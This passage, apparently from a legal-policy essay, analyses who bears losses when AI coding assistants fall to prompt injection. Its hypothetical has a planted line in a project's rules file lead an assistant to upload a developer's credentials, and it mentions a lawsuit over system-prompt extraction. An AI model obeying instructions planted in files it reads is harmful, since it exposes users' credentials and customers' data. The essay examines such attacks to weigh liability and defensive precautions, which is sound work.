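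The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Users can't reasonably avoid harm from instructions hidden in text they can't see, but showing substantial harm can be harder. In 2017 a judge dismissed the agency's unfairness claim against D-Link, a maker of routers and cameras, because the agency hadn't alleged actual harm to consumers. Claims that D-Link had misrepresented its security continued, and in 2019 the company settled and agreed to run a software security programme. A vendor that advertises a sandbox as secure therefore takes more legal risk than one that makes no promise.

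In February 2025, OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in a US court, accusing it of using prompt injection to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt. The claim was against the alleged attacker, who had typed the text directly, so it did not address what a tool maker owes a user who opens a stranger's project. US law still has no settled answer to that question.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government body that writes technical standards, may help define reasonable care. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents and named indirect prompt injection among the threats. In February, the center began an initiative on standards for agents, and another part of NIST published a concept paper on identifying agents and controlling what they are authorised to do. Controlling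 authorisation is close to the confused deputy problem.

NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies. A court could still use it as evidence of what a careful company would have done, and federal agencies can write it into their contracts. A clear standard would also protect a tool maker that followed it.

### The rules file again, for a hobbyist and a company

Suppose first that the developer in the rules-file example is a hobbyist in Germany with her own Claude subscription. The stranger who planted the line is legally responsible for the theft of her credentials, but she will probably never find him.

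Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the European Economic Area and Switzerland limit her claim to six months' payments or €100, whichever is greater. They also preserve rights that a company can't legally remove, including the right under a 2019 EU directive to a digital service with the security a consumer can reasonably expect. On that basis, she could demand a repair or a partial refund. Whether she can also recover the cloud bill depends on German law, because the directive leaves damages to each country.

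She can't recover the bill under the Product Liability Directive, because the bill is a purely financial loss. If the assistant had wiped her private files instead, she would have a real chance of compensation. Anthropic could argue that she was at fault for trusting the project, and she could reply that the dialog never showed her the line.

A freelancer is worse off, because she faces the same risks as a company but has no legal team. The same consumer terms forbid business use, so she may lose her protection as a consumer, and the directive excludes her work data.

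Suppose the developer works for a company and the credentials unlock its customers' records. Under the EU's data protection law, the company has to keep personal data secure and usually has 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator. If it failed to keep the data secure, its customers can claim compensation. The company can't use its contract with Anthropic or Anysphere as a defense against those claims, because the customers never signed it.

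The company can then try to recover its costs from the vendor, but the contract excludes indirect damages and caps liability at an amount such as 12 months' fees. The company can't claim under the Product Liability Directive, which compensates only natural persons. From December 2027, regulators could fine the tool maker for an insecure default, but a fine would not repay the company.

In the United States the result is similar for both. The hobbyist has a small contract claim, and some terms, such as OpenAI's, require arbitration unless she opts out within 30 days. The company has a negligence claim, but the contract limits it and the rule on financial loss may defeat it. In either place, an employer that wants to recover more than a year's fees has to negotiate a higher limit before an attack.

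Evidence could decide any of these claims. Without a log, neither side can easily show that line 23 of the rules file caused the upload. The provider may have a copy of the prompt even if the customer thought it had arranged otherwise. For models it designates as covered, Anthropic can keep inputs and outputs for safety reviews even if it had earlier agreed to keep nothing.

### Should the law put more of the loss on vendors?

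Supporters of stricter liability can point out that the vendors' contracts are much alike. A developer who dislikes Anthropic's liability cap will find nearly the same one at Cursor, so she can't choose a vendor that accepts more responsibility. The vendor sets the defaults and writes the terms, but someone else pays when the defaults fail. Anderson warned about this arrangement when he compared British and American banks.

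Vendors can also spread the cost across their users. If one user in 10,000 lost $5,000 each year, a vendor with a million users would face $500,000 in annual claims, or 50 cents per user. Few subscribers would notice that in the price, but $5,000 could be a serious loss for a freelancer. Having to pay would also give vendors a reason to reduce successful attacks.

The first objection is that these losses may come in clusters, because an attack that works on one developer tends to work on others who use the same model and tool. A large vendor could survive 100 claims a year for decades and still struggle with 100,000 in a week. Insurers dislike this kind of risk, and a small company might not be able to buy cover at a reasonable price.

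Full compensation would also give users less reason to take care. An employer that left live production credentials on every laptop would make each attack far more expensive, and the tool maker can't see or control that. Courts can reduce the award when the claimant was careless, but they would then have to decide whether accepting a trust dialog was careless. The research on approval prompts suggests that most people would have accepted it too.

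Vendors can also fairly object that nobody has defined an adequate level of resistance. If they had to pay whenever an injection succeeded, they would be insuring customers against a weakness that no one knows how to remove. Some would respond by disabling useful features, such as package installation, and careful users would lose those features too.

Liability for missing precautions avoids much of this. The law could require a tool maker to turn on a sandbox where practical, show users unfamiliar rules files before loading them, and log what enters the context window. A tool maker would pay for harm that a missing precaution would have prevented, whatever its contract said, but would owe nothing extra for attacks that succeeded despite the required precautions. Model providers could similarly be required to disclose tested attack success rates.

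The Cyber Resilience Act is already close to this approach, because regulators can penalise an insecure product before anyone suffers a loss. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's model supports the approach for parties who can't bargain with each other. The Act lacks a simple way for freelancers and small companies to get compensation. A modest extension would let them recover financial losses when a vendor had broken a specific security duty. The list of duties would need regular revision, since precautions that work against this year's attacks may not work against next year's.

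Small and open-source authors have the strongest case against broad liability, since the threat of one claim could persuade a volunteer to delete his plugin. EU law therefore exempts non-commercial free software and makes a company that sells it inside a product liable for that product. The Product Liability Directive also lets a small software supplier and its business customer agree that the customer won't try to recover compensation from the supplier, but an injured person can still claim from either.

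The exemption could tempt a company to move its riskiest features into a free plugin. The Cyber Resilience Act limits this by treating free software as commercial when its maker uses it to earn money from other services. That rule doesn't protect someone who connects a volunteer's plugin to a model with her own API key. She could still bring a claim against the model provider if the model was defective, but a missing sandbox is a defect in the plugin, and the plugin's author isn't liable to her.
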